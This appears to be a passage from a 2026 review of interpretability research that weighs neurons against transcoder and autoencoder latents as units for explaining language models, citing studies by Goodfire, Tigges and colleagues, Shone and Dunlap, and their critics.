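A transcoder can be expected to rediscover neurons, since it is trained to copy a layer whose output is a sum of their contributions. The result doesn't carry over directly to dictionaries for the main activations that pass from layer to layer, because those activations have no neurons to rediscover. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found cases where transcoders had an advantage. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent chosen for each phrase was most active on it 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word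 for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while some transcoder latents combined a few neurons into a clean unit for "red". The researchers are unsure whether the model uses units like these.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

The boldest claims come from Cammarata at Goodfire, whose informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find it, now says that no later part of the network reads the car feature from that combination of neurons. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI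 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. But if a chain of associations is enough to count several inputs as one job, many arbitrary mixtures would also count, because a determined reader could find a chain for them. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes, and treats them as a rough guide.

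In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and sorted its strong activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

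AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

- A judge used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
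- A model used the description to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random texts make the detection test easy for neurons, as they do for latents. If a neuron were strongly active in 3% of passages, and the judge correctly classified 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest, only 37% of the passages it flagged would strongly activate the neuron. The simulation test is more demanding because a description must preserve the neuron's effect as well as predict its activity. This test resembles Leo Gao's proposed measure for complete explanations, but covers only strong activations, one neuron at a time.

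Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers, support the return to neurons with evidence about what neurons output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its published description, based on when it is active, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

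In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Like autoencoders, neurons therefore struggle to beat simple baselines at detection, but using them does not require training a dictionary first.

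### Criticisms of the neuron results

The result about removing weak activations comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own figure also excludes a group of neurons that processes every token and that the team did not reduce. Including that group raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together would lower it to 12%.

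These totals cover everything a model does on a token. A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as in the circuits of Arora and colleagues, but even those circuits can be too large for a person to interpret easily. Even if each neuron is readable on its own, an explanation of complex behaviour may not be, because much of it lies in how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

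The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the model's own routing. Neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that some of the selectivity comes from limiting each neuron to a subset of tokens. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the routing depends less on the token.

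testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. An explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and readable neurons on ordinary text don't guarantee that. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple baseline, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Goodfire does not appear to have replied to either post. inneratom-ai plans a further study to test the 90% figure.

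### When a unit counts as the model's own

A dictionary latent should at least reappear across seeds and dictionary sizes. Since all runs of one design may share the same bias, it should also reappear in designs that limit latent activity differently. It should then account for part of what the model computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing how a transcoder's output and the real layer's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that match neurons gave the same score on their own, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. This is evidence against the remaining latents being parts of the layer's mechanism, but only for small changes, because the researchers did not test larger interventions.

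Neurons clearly exist, but their defenders still have to show that neurons are the right level at which to explain a model, and that the descriptions cover the activity that matters. Combinations of weak activations could be important even if removing them raises the average loss only slightly, because a rare behaviour contributes little to an average. The descriptions also need to score better than those the same procedure produces for arbitrary directions. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of circuits, and the gap between such baselines and neurons is more informative than a high score for neurons alone. If random directions had almost as few roles as neurons, the simplicity of the neuron descriptions would come from the text or the method of analysis.

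The right units may also differ between parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to store overlapping features in their main activations but not in their neurons, because the main activations need compression much more and overlap in both places would create too much interference. If so, neurons could be the right units for the layers that compute with them, while explaining the main activations would still require a dictionary or something like it.
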